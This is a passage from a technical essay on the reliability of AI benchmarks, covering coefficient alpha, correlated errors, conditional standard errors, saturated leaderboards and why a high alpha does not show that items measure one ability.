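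Longer tests can have the same problem. If a test has 100 questions on 20 passages, with loadings of 0.2 and an extra covariance of 0.20 between questions on the same passage, alpha is 0.83 but the common factor's share is 0.69. One remedy, which *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm* describes for a related family of models, is to treat all the questions on a passage as a single item worth several points. Alpha computed from the 20 passage scores is 0.69, equal to the common factor's share. In the four-question example, the same remedy lowers alpha to 0.49.

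Besides passages, McNeish lists item order, time pressure, and feelings that change during the test as causes of correlated errors, and cites a finding that such errors can make alpha up to 20% too high. Negative correlations can make alpha too low, but positive ones are more common. Factor studies of AI leaderboards, described in a later section, also find associations between benchmarks that the factors don't explain.

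Whether the alpha of 0.68 in the four-question example exceeds the reliability depends on why answers to questions about the same passage are correlated. Suppose one passage is about volcanoes and some test takers know a lot about them. They would do well on both questions about it every time they took the test, so their knowledge is part of their true scores. True-score variance is then 6.4 out of a total variance of 8.2, so the reliability is 0.78 and alpha is below it, as the theorem requires.

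Suppose instead that some test takers misread a sentence in the passage, got both questions wrong, and would read it correctly on another occasion. The misreading is then a measurement error that affects two items at once. The reliability is only 0.49, so alpha is far too high. Both explanations produce the same covariances, so we can't tell from one score table which is true.

### The dispute over whether to use alpha

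McNeish thinks that researchers should give up alpha. Items written by different people for different purposes are unlikely to measure an ability equally well, so alpha will usually be too low, and correlated errors may make it too high by an unknown amount. A coefficient called omega, which allows unequal loadings, gives the same value as alpha when the loadings are equal, so there seems to be little reason to assume that they are. But McNeish reviewed 118 studies published in three leading psychology journals between 2014 and 2016, and found that 109 had assessed reliability with alpha alone.

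Klaas Sijtsma was once a prominent critic of alpha. His *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness* (2008) described major problems with it both as an estimate of reliability and as a measure of internal consistency. By 2021 he and Pfadt were defending it, though only as a lower bound. They point out that alpha equals reliability under essential tau-equivalence, a condition no real test meets exactly. A lower bound is meant for the cases where that condition fails. Test makers also have reasons to want high reliability figures, since publishers and health insurers may demand them, so an estimate that is slightly too low protects against overstating reliability. Eunseong Cho, one of three psychometricians who wrote commentaries on their article, was not persuaded. According to Sijtsma and Pfadt's *Rejoinder* (2021), Cho holds that an estimator should always be unbiased.

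The strength of this defence depends on how far alpha falls below the reliability. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* puts the shortfall at no more than a few hundredths if the items are not too far from unidimensional, but notes that this figure comes from simulations and may vary with their design. An alpha of 0.90 is useful because it places the reliability between 0.90 and 1, but an alpha of zero, as for the shoe-size total, does not narrow the possible range. Sijtsma and Pfadt accept this and advise using alpha only for items that are roughly unidimensional, after checking with a factor analysis.

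That advice considerably weakens the case for alpha, because someone who has already fitted a well-supported factor model can calculate omega from it with little extra work. Ellis (2021), in *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities*, asks why anyone with an undisputed model would then prefer alpha. I think the defenders are right about the theorem, and McNeish is right about what to report once such a model exists.

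The argument about correlated errors is harder to settle because the two sides use "error" differently. In factor analysis, it often means whatever the common factor leaves unexplained, while in classical test theory it means whatever would average out over repetitions. Sijtsma and Pfadt use the classical meaning. Their example is a maze puzzle that is meant to measure planning but also depends on quick, well-coordinated hands. Both would affect a child's score every time the child took the test, so both belong to the true score. They also argue that reliability belongs to a combination of test, group and procedure, so a test given with loud noise halfway through has a different reliability from the same test given in silence. They conclude that, for any such combination, alpha never exceeds the reliability in the population.

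This works for the readers who know about volcanoes, but not for those who misread a sentence. Sijtsma and Pfadt's own derivation assumes that a person's scores on different measures are independent over repetitions, and a momentary lapse that spoils two answers breaks that assumption. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply to such data. Whether such lapses are common depends on the test takers and can't be settled by definition.

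Ellis questions whether a test has a single reliability for alpha to bound. Suppose people take a test on one day, in one place, and one rater scores it. Repeating the test could mean changing the day, the place, the rater, or some combination of these. Each choice gives different true scores and may give a different reliability.

Ellis then shows that, without further assumptions or data, we can always choose true scores for which alpha is a lower bound on reliability. If we define each true score as the observed score, all errors are zero and therefore uncorrelated, and the reliability is 1, which alpha cannot exceed. This definition is absurd as a description of people, but no data from one sitting can contradict it.

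Ellis prefers Cronbach's reading, in which the items are a sample from a large pool. Its advantage is that the data contain many items per test taker but only one attempt at each item. If an examiner drew 40 questions a year from a pool of 1,000, alpha would be about right on average over the years, but it could be well off in any single year, especially with a short test. Ellis simulated 1,000 five-item tests drawn from a pool that measured two unrelated abilities, with 10,000 test takers per test, and alpha ranged from 0.16 to 0.75. In reply, Sijtsma and Pfadt argue that true scores defined by a pool of items are about as hypothetical as true scores defined by repetitions.

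To apply this reading to a benchmark, the analyst must consider what was sampled. If the benchmark's author chose passages and then wrote five questions on each, a new version would have new passages. A model's knowledge of volcanoes would then count as luck, even though it is stable, because it helps only if a passage happens to be about volcanoes. The analyst should therefore compute alpha from the passage scores.

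The inequality, the condition for equality and the effect of a given covariance on alpha can all be proved mathematically, but the choice between 0.49 and 0.78 in the reading example depends on what counts as a repetition of the test and on why the answers are correlated.

### Estimates from a sample

The theorem applies to a whole population of test takers. Lewis warns that alpha calculated from a sample is not a lower bound for the population's reliability. If the items are essentially tau-equivalent, alpha equals reliability in the population, so alpha calculated from a sample will be too high nearly half the time.

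The estimates are slightly too low on average. For normally distributed scores and essentially tau-equivalent items, the average estimate for N test takers is

1 − (1 − alpha) × (N − 1)/(N − 3)

where alpha is the population value. If that is 0.80, the average estimate is 0.74 with ten test takers and just under 0.80 with a hundred. The scatter around the average is a bigger worry. Woodward and Bentler proposed a correction in 1978, which Sijtsma and Pfadt describe: multiply 1 minus the estimate by a factor from the F distribution, a standard statistical table, and subtract the result from 1. For 20 test takers and 50 items, the factor for 95% confidence is about 1.6. An estimated alpha of 0.85 then supports only the claim that the reliability is at least 0.76, and even that depends on whether the assumed distribution fits the data.

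Small samples also call for caution with bounds that improve on alpha in theory. Alpha is the third of six lower bounds that Guttman published in 1945, and the fourth is the highest alpha obtainable by dividing the test into two parts. Later psychometricians derived the greatest lower bound, which is the lowest reliability that the covariances allow if errors are uncorrelated. Both the fourth bound and the greatest lower bound require a search for an extreme value, which tends to pick up chance patterns in the data. In simulations by Oosterwijk, Van der Ark and Sijtsma with 50 to 1,000 test takers, between 78% and 100% of the estimates from these two methods exceeded the true reliability. Sijtsma was once fairly positive about the greatest lower bound, but he and Pfadt now recommend using it "with great restraint".

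## Error bars from alpha, and the assumption of equal error for every test taker

Someone choosing between a model that scored 74 and one that scored 71 needs an error bar in score points. Getting one from a reliability takes a line of algebra:

var(E) = var(X) − var(T) = var(X) × (1 − reliability)

The square root of this is the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in a score:

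standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

Here SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores. If the SD is 5 points and the reliability is 0.90, the standard error is 5 × √0.10, or 1.58 points. If the errors are roughly normal, about 95% of observed scores will lie within 3.1 points of the true score.

In practice, analysts use alpha in place of the reliability. The error bar is then too wide when alpha underestimates the reliability, and too narrow when correlated errors inflate alpha.

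The difference between two models' scores has a wider error bar than either score alone, because both scores contain error. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √2 × 1.58, or 2.24 points. Two models need to be about 4.4 points apart before the gap exceeds what error alone would usually produce. Even a very high alpha can leave a wide margin. *Evaluating the psychometric properties of the 24-item and 12-item real relationship inventory-client* examines a therapy questionnaire scored from 24 to 120, with an alpha of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 19.5. The standard error is 3.38 points, and a client's score has to change by 9.4 points for the change to count as reliable.

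*Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) points out that the standard error depends less than reliability does on the group taking the test. The benchmark whose reliability fell from 0.80 to 0.20 when only similar models took it had a standard error of 4.5 points both times.

Centring an error bar on the observed score also overlooks the good luck that high scores tend to include. Revelle and Condon therefore estimate a true score by moving the observed score towards the group average, so that its distance from the average is multiplied by the reliability. In their example, trainee pilots average 50 points and the reliability is 0.5, so a pilot who scores 70 has an estimated true score of 60.

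Revelle and Condon then use the ordinary standard error, 14.1 points, to get a 95% interval from 32 to 88, which is too wide. If true scores and errors are normally distributed, the standard error around the adjusted estimate is the ordinary one multiplied by √reliability. That gives 10 points and an interval from 40 to 80. On a benchmark with a reliability of 0.90, the adjustment takes only one point off a model that scored 10 points above average, but it always lowers the score of the model at the top of a leaderboard.

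### Where equal error comes in

So far, the errors don't have to be equally large for everyone, because var(E) is a group average. For Briggs's students Derek and Ben, whose errors have standard deviations of 2 and 1, var(E) is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. The standard error for the pair is therefore 1.58 points, which is the same as in the example above only by coincidence. This is a fair summary of the pair, but it is too small for Derek and too large for Ben.

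Statisticians call equal error variance at every level homoskedasticity. Alpha doesn't require it, and neither does the theorem that alpha is a lower bound on reliability, because both use only variances and covariances for the whole group. *Standard Errors for Reliability Coefficients* describes classical test theory as a model that places no restrictions on test data. Equal error becomes an assumption only when someone puts the same ±1.58 error bar on every score.

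Classical test theory's definition of a true score gives each test taker a separate distribution of errors. The assumption of equal error comes from how people use the theory, but they often attribute it to the theory itself. For example, *A Comparison of the Psychometric Properties of PROMIS Computer Adaptive Tests*, a study of knee-replacement patients, describes questionnaires developed under classical theory as "assuming all scores have the same SEM".

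### Lord's binomial error model

With right-or-wrong items, equal error is hardly ever realistic. Frederic Lord's binomial error model, from the 1950s, gives the size of the error at each level. Suppose that an examiner draws n items at random from a large pool, and that a model can solve a proportion p of the pool. Each item then has a probability p of being one the model solves, so the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution, with

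standard error = √(n × p × (1 − p))

On 100 items, the standard error is 5.0 points for a model with a true success rate of 50% and 2.2 points for one with a true success rate of 95%. The stronger model fails few items in the pool, so its score varies less from one draw of 100 items to another.

The error here comes from which items the examiner happens to draw. Even if a model always solves the same half of the pool, its score would vary by about 5 points from one draw to the next.

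We don't know p, but we can estimate the standard error from an observed score x as √(x(n − x)/(n − 1)), which gives 4.4 points for a score of 74 out of 100. The formula gives zero for a perfect score, which isn't credible because a model with a true rate of 97% would get 100 out of 100 about one time in twenty.

Lord's formula also counts luck that all the models share. If the questions drawn happen to be hard, every model loses points, but the ranking may hardly change. The error variance implied by alpha leaves this shared luck out. For the earlier table of six models and four items, that variance is 0.55, while Lord's estimates average 0.72. Lord's error bars suit a claim about how much of the question pool a model can solve, but they are somewhat too wide for comparing models that answered the same questions.

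Lee, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Investigation of Various Reliability Statistics*, checked such formulas against real answers. They divided an 80-item multiple-choice test into two balanced forms of 40 items and compared 3,000 people's scores on the two. Alpha was 0.874 on one form and 0.870 on the other, and the scores correlated at 0.874, so alpha predicted the agreement for the whole group almost exactly. But the errors were largest in the middle of the score range and much smaller at both ends. Lord's formula gave larger error estimates than methods that exclude shared difficulty. All the answers came from one session, so the comparison includes error from the choice of items but not from people having good or bad days.

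### Why smaller errors at the ceiling don't help

Under the binomial model, very strong models have the smallest errors in score points. But their scores are squeezed together just below 100, so a small error can be large compared with the differences between them. To see both effects, we need a scale of ability that doesn't stop at 100.

Item response theory provides one. It is a family of statistical models that relate the probability of a right answer to the test taker's ability and the properties of the item. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the probability depends only on ability minus difficulty:

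P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

How precisely a test measures a given ability depends on the test information, I. For the Rasch model, I is the sum of P(1 − P) over all items, where P is the test taker's chance of solving the item, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√I. An item adds 0.25 to the information if that chance is 50%, but only about 0.01 if it is 99%.

That same sum is the error variance of the score on a fixed set of items. It is also the number of points by which the expected score rises for each unit of ability. Towards the ceiling, the error in points therefore shrinks in proportion to √I, but the differences between models shrink faster, in proportion to I. For 100 items of equal difficulty:

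| Chance of solving each item | Standard error in score points | Points per unit of ability | Standard error in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 25 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 4.8 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose two models are half a unit of ability apart. If the weaker one has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly, their expected scores are 50 and 62, and the standard error of the difference is 7.0 points. If the weaker one has a 99% chance, the expected scores are 99.0 and 99.4, and the standard error is 1.3 points. The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of 1.8 standard errors in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

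Lee and colleagues found this reversal in their data. When they estimated abilities from the same answers, the errors formed a U instead of an inverted U. When they converted the number of correct answers to a reporting scale from 100 to 130, the errors formed an elongated M. So where the test is most precise depends on the scale chosen.

The choice of theory can greatly change the estimated reliability. *Measurement precision at the cut score in medical multiple choice exams* estimated reliability at the pass mark, and the estimate exceeded 0.8 in 97% of the exams under item response theory but in only 30% under classical theory. The pass marks averaged 56.7% of questions right, near the middle of the range, where errors measured in points are largest and errors measured in ability are smallest.

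### How well one alpha summarizes the range

Conditional reliability puts the precision at each ability level on the same 0-to-1 scale as alpha. If the abilities in the group have a variance of σ², it is

conditional reliability = σ² / (σ² + 1/I)

This is the reliability the ability estimates would have if everyone in the group were measured as imprecisely as test takers at that level. With σ² = 1, the 100-item test in the table has a conditional reliability of 0.96 for a model with a 50% chance of answering each item correctly, 0.83 if the chance is 95%, and 0.50 if it is 99%.

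Another common version is 1 − 1/(σ² × I). *Structural validity and measurement invariance of the Japanese version*, a study of a six-question distress scale, uses it with σ² = 1, so an information of 5 gives a reliability of 0.80, compared with 0.83 from the first formula. The two formulas nearly agree when information is high but differ widely at the ceiling, where the first gives the 99% model a reliability of 0.50 and the second gives it about zero.

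*Reliability representativeness* (McNeish and Dumas, 2025) proposes a way to check whether alpha is a fair summary of the whole range. The accompanying software fits a Rasch model, in which the total score carries all the information about ability, and uses the first formula to calculate the conditional reliability at every possible total. It also calculates alpha with a 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability given the data and the statistical model. McNeish and Dumas then calculate the percentage of test takers whose conditional reliability is above, within or below that interval. If most are within it, alpha describes a typical score reasonably well. An analyst can also look up the conditional reliability at one important score, such as a pass mark.

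The credible interval around alpha is an awkward standard for benchmarks because its width depends on the number of test takers. In a sample of thousands, it is so narrow that most people's conditional reliabilities can fall outside it even when they differ little from alpha. With only twenty models, alpha is so uncertain that a large mismatch can go unnoticed. The software also accepts a fixed margin, such as 0.05 either side of alpha, which seems the better choice here. Alpha also concerns total scores, while the conditional reliabilities concern abilities, so some disagreement between them may come from the change of scale, as the medical exams show.

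A test can measure some people more precisely than others. *Psychometric validation of the informed consent assessment scale* reports an alpha of 0.837 for a set of right-or-wrong items. Under the Rasch model, reliability peaks near 0.8 for people about two units below the average ability. The items therefore measure weak test takers best, as expected of an easy test.

### A saturated benchmark

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models solve nearly all of it. Suppose ten older models and ten leading models take 100 items, and each model's chance of answering correctly is the same on every item. The older models' chances run from 30% to 75% in steps of 5 percentage points. Five of the leading models have a 98% chance and the other five have 99%. The items are parallel, so alpha equals the reliability, apart from sampling error.

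The true scores of all twenty models have a variance of 632 and the average error variance is 12, so alpha is 0.98. Among the ten leading models, the true-score variance is only 0.25 and the average error variance is 1.5, which gives a reliability of 0.14. If a 99% model and a 98% model take the test, the better one scores higher only about 61% of the time. They tie 21% of the time, and the worse one scores higher the other 18%.

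The alpha of 0.98 is correct, but it reflects how easily the benchmark separates leading models from older ones, and few people need a benchmark for that. A single standard error for the whole group would be 3.5 points, which is too small for the models near 50% and more than twice what it should be for the leaders. Correcting it for the leaders would narrow their error bars but wouldn't make them any easier to rank.

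A textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford's AIMS Lab makes the same argument using test information. Once the leading models' ability exceeds the difficulty of every item, the test's information about them approaches zero and their conditional reliability drops sharply, even if overall reliability stays high.

The Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors use to rate consciousness after an injury, shows a similar problem. *Psychometric analysis of the Glasgow Coma Scale and its sub-scale scores* analysed a sample in which more than 80% of patients had the same total score. Alpha was 0.93, but a Rasch-based reliability index was negative. The paper calls the alpha "artificially high". I'd put it differently, because the scale may well separate badly injured patients from the rest, even though it can't separate patients with the same score.

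### What to report instead

The simplest improvement is to print a separate standard error beside each model's score. Lord's formula uses only the score and the number of items. For scores near 0 or 100, a binomial confidence interval is safer than a plus-or-minus figure. *Test Reliability and CSEM in Educational Measurement* (Liu, Lee and Liang, 2025) provides free software for this method and several others.

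If people will use the benchmark to choose among leading models, its authors should also report reliability for those models alone. *Validation of the Kidsights Measurement Tool*, which concerns a questionnaire on child development, reports reliability within age groups, because an overall reliability overstates precision when children are compared only with others of the same age. The formula is 1 minus the ratio of the error variance to the variance of estimated scores within the age group. The same calculation gives 0.14 for the ten leading models above. It is best to choose the group by something other than scores on the same benchmark, such as release date, because top scorers tend to have scored high partly by luck.

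Another option is to count how many test takers the test measures precisely. *Psychometric properties and reference values of nine PROMIS parent-proxy measures* counts the children whose ability estimates have a standard error of at most 0.32, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.90 when abilities have a variance of 1. A benchmark could report the same count for the models released in the past year.

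Any report that averages precision over a group should name its formula. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026), which covers 889 datasets, stresses that this applies even to "marginal" reliability, the usual average in item response theory. The term can mean several things, depending on which error variance the analyst averages and over which distribution of abilities. Lee and colleagues got reliabilities of 0.80, 0.88 and 0.87 on one of their 40-item forms by applying three formulas to the same kind of ability estimate.

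Better reporting can reveal that a benchmark is saturated, but fixing the problem requires items that the leading models sometimes fail. In the Rasch model, one item that an AI model has an even chance of solving provides as much information about its ability as 25 items that it solves 99% of the time.

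## Why a high alpha does not show that a test measures one ability

Researchers often report alpha as evidence that a test's items all measure the same thing, a claim that has little to do with stable scores. For example, *Value Portrait* (2025), a benchmark of the values that language models express, reported alphas from 0.76 for "tradition" to 0.96 for "power" and took them as a sign that the benchmark consistently measures the intended values.

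This reading goes back to Cronbach, who wrote in 1951 that a high alpha indicates "high first factor saturation", meaning that a single factor accounts for much of the total score. Hattie's *Methodology Review* (1985) describes how many later researchers repeated the claim, until alpha became perhaps the most widely used index of unidimensionality. Sijtsma suspects that the reading survives partly because a single number that seems to show both reliability and validity is so convenient.

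### The mean and the pattern

The case against this reading follows from the formula for alpha. For a test with k items, alpha is k² times the mean inter-item covariance, divided by the variance of the total score. Two tests with the same number of items, total variance and mean covariance therefore have the same alpha. But as Sijtsma and Pfadt point out, the number of common factors depends on how the covariances are distributed among the pairs of items, which can't be recovered from their mean.

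Cortina illustrates the point with the correlations from two imaginary four-item tests. In the first, every pair of items correlates equally:

| Test 1 | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 2 | 0.30 | | |
| Item 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | |
| Item 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the second, the items form two pairs:

| Test 2 | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 2 | 0.70 | | |
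| Item 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
| Item 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

A single factor with equal loadings would produce the first table. We might see the second if items 1 and 2 were about arithmetic and items 3 and 4 about French grammar. The mean correlation in the second table is (2 × 0.70 + 4 × 0.10)/6 = 0.30, the same as in the first, so both tests have a standardized alpha of 4 × 0.30/(1 + 3 × 0.30) = 0.63.

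Splitting each test in half shows how they differ. All three splits of Test 1 give a coefficient of 0.63. For Test 2, the split that puts arithmetic in one half and French in the other gives 0.21, and the other two splits each give 0.84. Alpha is the average over the three splits, so it is 0.63 for both tests and does not reflect this difference.

Cortina calculated that Test 2 is also more reliable. If someone wrote a second version of each test with the same composition, the two versions of Test 1 would correlate at 0.63 and the two versions of Test 2 at 0.84. The correlation of 0.70 within each pair of items in Test 2 implies that its items contain much less error than those in Test 1.

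Sijtsma gives a similar example with three six-item tests. The items form three unrelated pairs in the first test and two unrelated triples in the second, and all six share a single factor in the third. He chose the covariances so that they add up to the same total in each test, and alpha is 0.533 for all three.

### Independent abilities in one total

In 1977 Samuel Green, Robert Lissitz and Stanley Mulaik published an example of a test in which no factor affects every item. The test has ten items and five unrelated factors, which we can think of as skills. Each item depends equally on two of the factors, and there is one item for each possible pair. Hattie describes the example in the most detail.

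Each factor accounts for 45% of the variance of the four items that depend on it. Two items that share a factor therefore correlate at 0.45, and two that share none correlate at zero, which is the case for 15 of the 45 pairs. The mean correlation is again 0.30, and with ten items that gives

alpha = 10 × 0.30 / (1 + 9 × 0.30) = 0.81

By the usual standards this is a good alpha, yet each skill accounts for only 19% of the variance in the total score. (Hattie and Cortina both print 0.45 as the loading, but it must be the squared loading, because loadings of 0.45 would give an alpha of only 0.61.)

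Green and his colleagues also ran simulations. Alpha rose with the number of items, as expected, but it also rose with the number of factors that each item depended on. With two or more factors per item and about 45 items, alpha easily passed 0.80. An index of unidimensionality should not rise when each item depends on more factors.

Cortina wanted to know how far this problem affects the shorter scales common in applied psychology. He calculated alpha for tests with one, two or three independent dimensions, 6, 12 or 18 items, and correlations of 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70 between items on the same dimension. Items on different dimensions were uncorrelated. These are the results for correlations of 0.50:

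| Independent dimensions | 6 items | 12 items | 18 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

Alpha falls as dimensions are added, if everything else stays the same. But an analyst who sees an alpha of 0.85 can't tell whether it comes from 18 items on two unrelated dimensions or from 6 items on one. Two independent dimensions also give 0.85 with only 12 items if the correlations within each are 0.70. Even with correlations of 0.30, 18 items on two dimensions reach 0.75. Cortina made the dimensions independent for simplicity, which is the case where alpha is lowest. In real tests the dimensions usually correlate, which raises alpha.

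### At benchmark length

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 500 test arithmetic and 500 test French grammar. Items correlate at 0.10 within each half and not at all across the halves, so a model's arithmetic score says nothing about its French. The mean correlation is just under 0.05, and

alpha = 1,000 × 0.04995 / (1 + 999 × 0.04995) = 0.98

A model that solves 450 arithmetic items and 150 French ones gets a total of 600, and so does a model with the opposite profile. The total is very stable for both, but it doesn't distinguish them.

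This alpha is correct, because each half has an alpha of 0.98 by itself, and adding two unrelated scores that are equally reliable gives a total with the same reliability. Alpha is still 0.91 if the 1,000 items cover ten unrelated abilities, with 100 items for each and the same correlation of 0.10 between items within each ability.

On very short tests, a high alpha can rule out some structures. Four items in two unrelated pairs can't have an alpha above 0.67, even if the items within each pair correlate perfectly. Sijtsma's remark that we learn "very little if anything" about unidimensionality from alpha is therefore a bit too strong for a four-item scale. But for 1,000 items in two unrelated halves, the maximum is 0.999, so almost any alpha is compatible with that structure.

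Long tests may also have more mixed content than short ones. Across the 889 datasets in *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?*, tests twice as long had only about a fifth less unreliability (1 minus the reliability). That is roughly half the improvement the textbook formula predicts, which the paper attributes to added items bringing in different content. This compares different tests, though, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone lengthened a particular one.

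Cortina recommends looking at how much the correlations vary, and offers an index that divides their standard deviation by approximately the square root of the number of item pairs. The index is zero for Test 1 and 0.13 for Test 2. It is a useful warning sign on a short questionnaire, but it shrinks as the number of pairs grows. For the arithmetic and French benchmark, which has 499,500 pairs, it would be about 0.00007.

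Reading the correlations wouldn't help much either. If the test takers are a hundred AI models, chance typically moves each correlation by about 0.10, which is as large as the difference between related and unrelated items here. Finding the two halves requires a method that uses all the correlations together, such as the factor models in the next section.

### One ability and a low alpha

A low alpha also does not show that a test measures more than one ability. Suppose four items share one factor and correlate at only 0.10 with one another. Alpha is 4 × 0.10/(1 + 3 × 0.10) = 0.31, which most researchers would consider very poor, even though the items measure only one ability. If we add 96 more items of the same kind, alpha rises to 0.92, and the test still measures only that ability.

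Sijtsma shows the same thing with test length held constant. He constructed seven six-item tests, each with exactly one common factor, and lowered the correlation between items from 0.60 in the first test to 0.04 in the last. Alpha fell from 0.90 to 0.20, as it should, because weaker correlations mean that the total score contains more noise. A low alpha on a new benchmark is a reason to add or improve items, but it doesn't refute the claim that they measure one ability.

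### Alpha after a factor analysis

Cortina proposes a more defensible version of the common reading, in which researchers first check for large departures from unidimensionality and then use alpha to measure how strong the single dimension is.

When there is already good evidence that a test has one factor, alpha measures how well the total score captures that factor. If the factor explains all the covariances and the loadings are equal, alpha equals the factor's share of the variance in total scores. In Test 1, the factor contributes 4.8 of the total variance of 7.6, so alpha is 4.8/7.6 = 0.63. If the loadings are unequal, alpha is a little lower than the factor's share.

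However, all the evidence that there is one factor comes from the earlier analysis. Cortina blurs this by writing that, once an analysis has suggested a single factor, alpha can be used "to conclude that the set of items is unidimensional". His reason is that such an analysis may find one factor even when the items correlate at only 0.10. But items that all correlate at 0.10 do have one factor, although a weak one.

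Cortina also says that a large alpha implies very little item-specific variance. This is true of the total score, where effects specific to single items largely cancel out, but it needn't be true of the items themselves. In the arithmetic and French benchmark, 90% of each item's variance is unrelated to either ability, yet alpha is 0.98.

A high alpha still has some use when a test measures several abilities. Cortina says that a multidimensional test with a high alpha measures something consistently, though we would still not know what. He accepts that its score might be good enough for a practical purpose like selection. A company that needs a model for both arithmetic and French might reasonably choose by the total score, if it accepts that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

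### Attributes whose parts need not correlate

In *Delimiting coefficient alpha from internal consistency and unidimensionality*, Sijtsma disputes the assumption, made in the argument so far, that a good test ought to measure one thing. He gives examples of attributes that imply neither internal consistency nor unidimensionality.

A checklist of stressful events might include divorce, burglary and bereavement. Each adds to the stress of a person's year, but being burgled doesn't make anyone more likely to be bereaved. The events belong on the list because each is stressful, so a lack of correlation between them would be no reason to drop any.

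Some AI benchmarks are like this checklist. Suppose one is meant to measure how much of a bookkeeper's work a model can do. It should include reading crumpled receipts and writing tactful payment reminders because bookkeepers do both, whether or not the models that are good at one are good at the other. If the reminders were deleted because they lower alpha, the benchmark would cover less of the job it was meant to measure. Panayides argues from educational data in *Coefficient Alpha: Interpret With Caution* that a very high alpha can be a sign that a test covers its subject too narrowly.

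A composite score of this kind supports fewer conclusions than a measure of one ability would. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, write that a safety score that combines separate behaviours may still rank models by overall safety, but can't show that one model is safer in any particular way. The weights also matter much more. If arithmetic and French are unrelated, a benchmark with 800 arithmetic items and 200 French ones can rank models quite differently from one with 500 of each, and we can judge which is better only by the intended use.

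Benchmark developers should therefore state what kind of attribute the score represents before calculating alpha. Otherwise, they could claim that the benchmark measures one reasoning ability if alpha is high, or "a broad range of skills" if it is low. For a composite, alpha may also be far below the reliability, as it was for the sum of shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar, so repeated runs are a better way to measure how stable the scores are.

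### One factor, but the wrong one

Hattie points out that showing a test to be unidimensional doesn't identify the dimension. In an old example that Hattie discusses, ten children, one from each of ten school grades, take ten items that test ten different abilities. Each item suits the level of one grade. Each older child passes every item that the next younger child passes and one more, so the answers form a perfect scale. KR-20 for this table is 0.89. Hattie accepts that the items measure one characteristic here, which we could call development, but it would be wrong to name the test after any one of the ten abilities.

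The way a test collects its answers can also produce a common factor. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 language models 29 scales and tasks that measure personality and attitudes to risk in people. Where choosing the high end of the scale counted towards the trait on all or nearly all items, alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96. Where about half the items counted in the opposite direction, alpha was negative, falling to −0.52 on one task. The models' answers had covaried mainly because each model leaned towards one end of the scale, or towards one labelled option, regardless of the item's content.

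Such questionnaires can also have high alphas and still fail to predict behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports alphas of 0.93 to 0.97, but also a gap between the models' self-reports and their behaviour.

Tests with right and wrong answers have similar problems. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examined about 1,000 items from bAbI, an older set of language tasks. The items are meant to test simple deduction. For example, if wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, what is Emily afraid of? A factor analysis sorted the items into three clusters that matched the correct answers almost perfectly. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one cluster, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. The differences between models therefore seem to depend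 partly on which animals they tend to name. The analysts could detect this unwanted influence because it produced several clusters.

Leaked answers could affect a whole benchmark and leave no such trace. Suppose twenty models reason equally well, and each has a 50% chance of solving any item on a 100-item benchmark. The answers then leak into the training data of ten of them, which raises their chance to 80% on every item. All the covariance between items now comes from the difference between the models that saw the answers and those that didn't. One factor explains it completely, the expected correlation between items is about 0.10, and alpha is about 0.92. If the benchmark's author wrote 100 new questions of the same difficulty, the ten models would drop back to 50%, and alpha would be close to zero.

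## Analyses that do test for one ability

The claim that one ability explains the scores on a benchmark becomes testable once we write it as a factor model. In the one-factor model, each item score is a constant, plus a multiple of the common factor F, plus a part that is unrelated to the other items. Leaving out the constant,

Xᵢ = λᵢ × F + eᵢ

The multiplier λᵢ is the item's loading. If we give F a variance of 1, the covariance between any two items is the product of their loadings:

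cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = λᵢ × λⱼ

Each item has only one loading, which is used in all of its covariances. Four items have six covariances but only four loadings, so the model may not fit. For example, cov(X₁, X₂) × cov(X₃, X₄) must equal cov(X₁, X₃) × cov(X₂, X₄), because both are the product of all four loadings. Cortina's Test 1, where every correlation is 0.30, meets this condition. In Test 2, the first product is 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 and the second is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. No set of loadings can reproduce those correlations, even though alpha is 0.63 for both tests.

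A one-factor model of a 100-item benchmark has to reproduce 4,950 covariances with 100 loadings. With only three items, the model has three loadings for three covariances, so it can usually fit perfectly even if the items measure more than one ability.

In a sample, chance always causes small departures from these equalities, so the analyst needs several steps to decide whether the departures are larger or more systematic than chance would produce.

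### Correlations between right-or-wrong items

The first step is to choose a measure of correlation between items. The ordinary Pearson correlation causes problems when items are scored right or wrong and differ in difficulty.

Suppose that 1% of models fail one item and 20% fail another. The two items correlate most strongly if every model that fails the first also fails the second. In that case 1% of models fail both, and the covariance is 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.008. The standard deviations are about 0.0995 and 0.4, so the correlation is 0.008/0.0398, or 0.20. No data with these failure rates can give a higher one. If the smaller failure rate is q and the larger is r, the ceiling is

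√( q(1 − r) / (r(1 − q)) )

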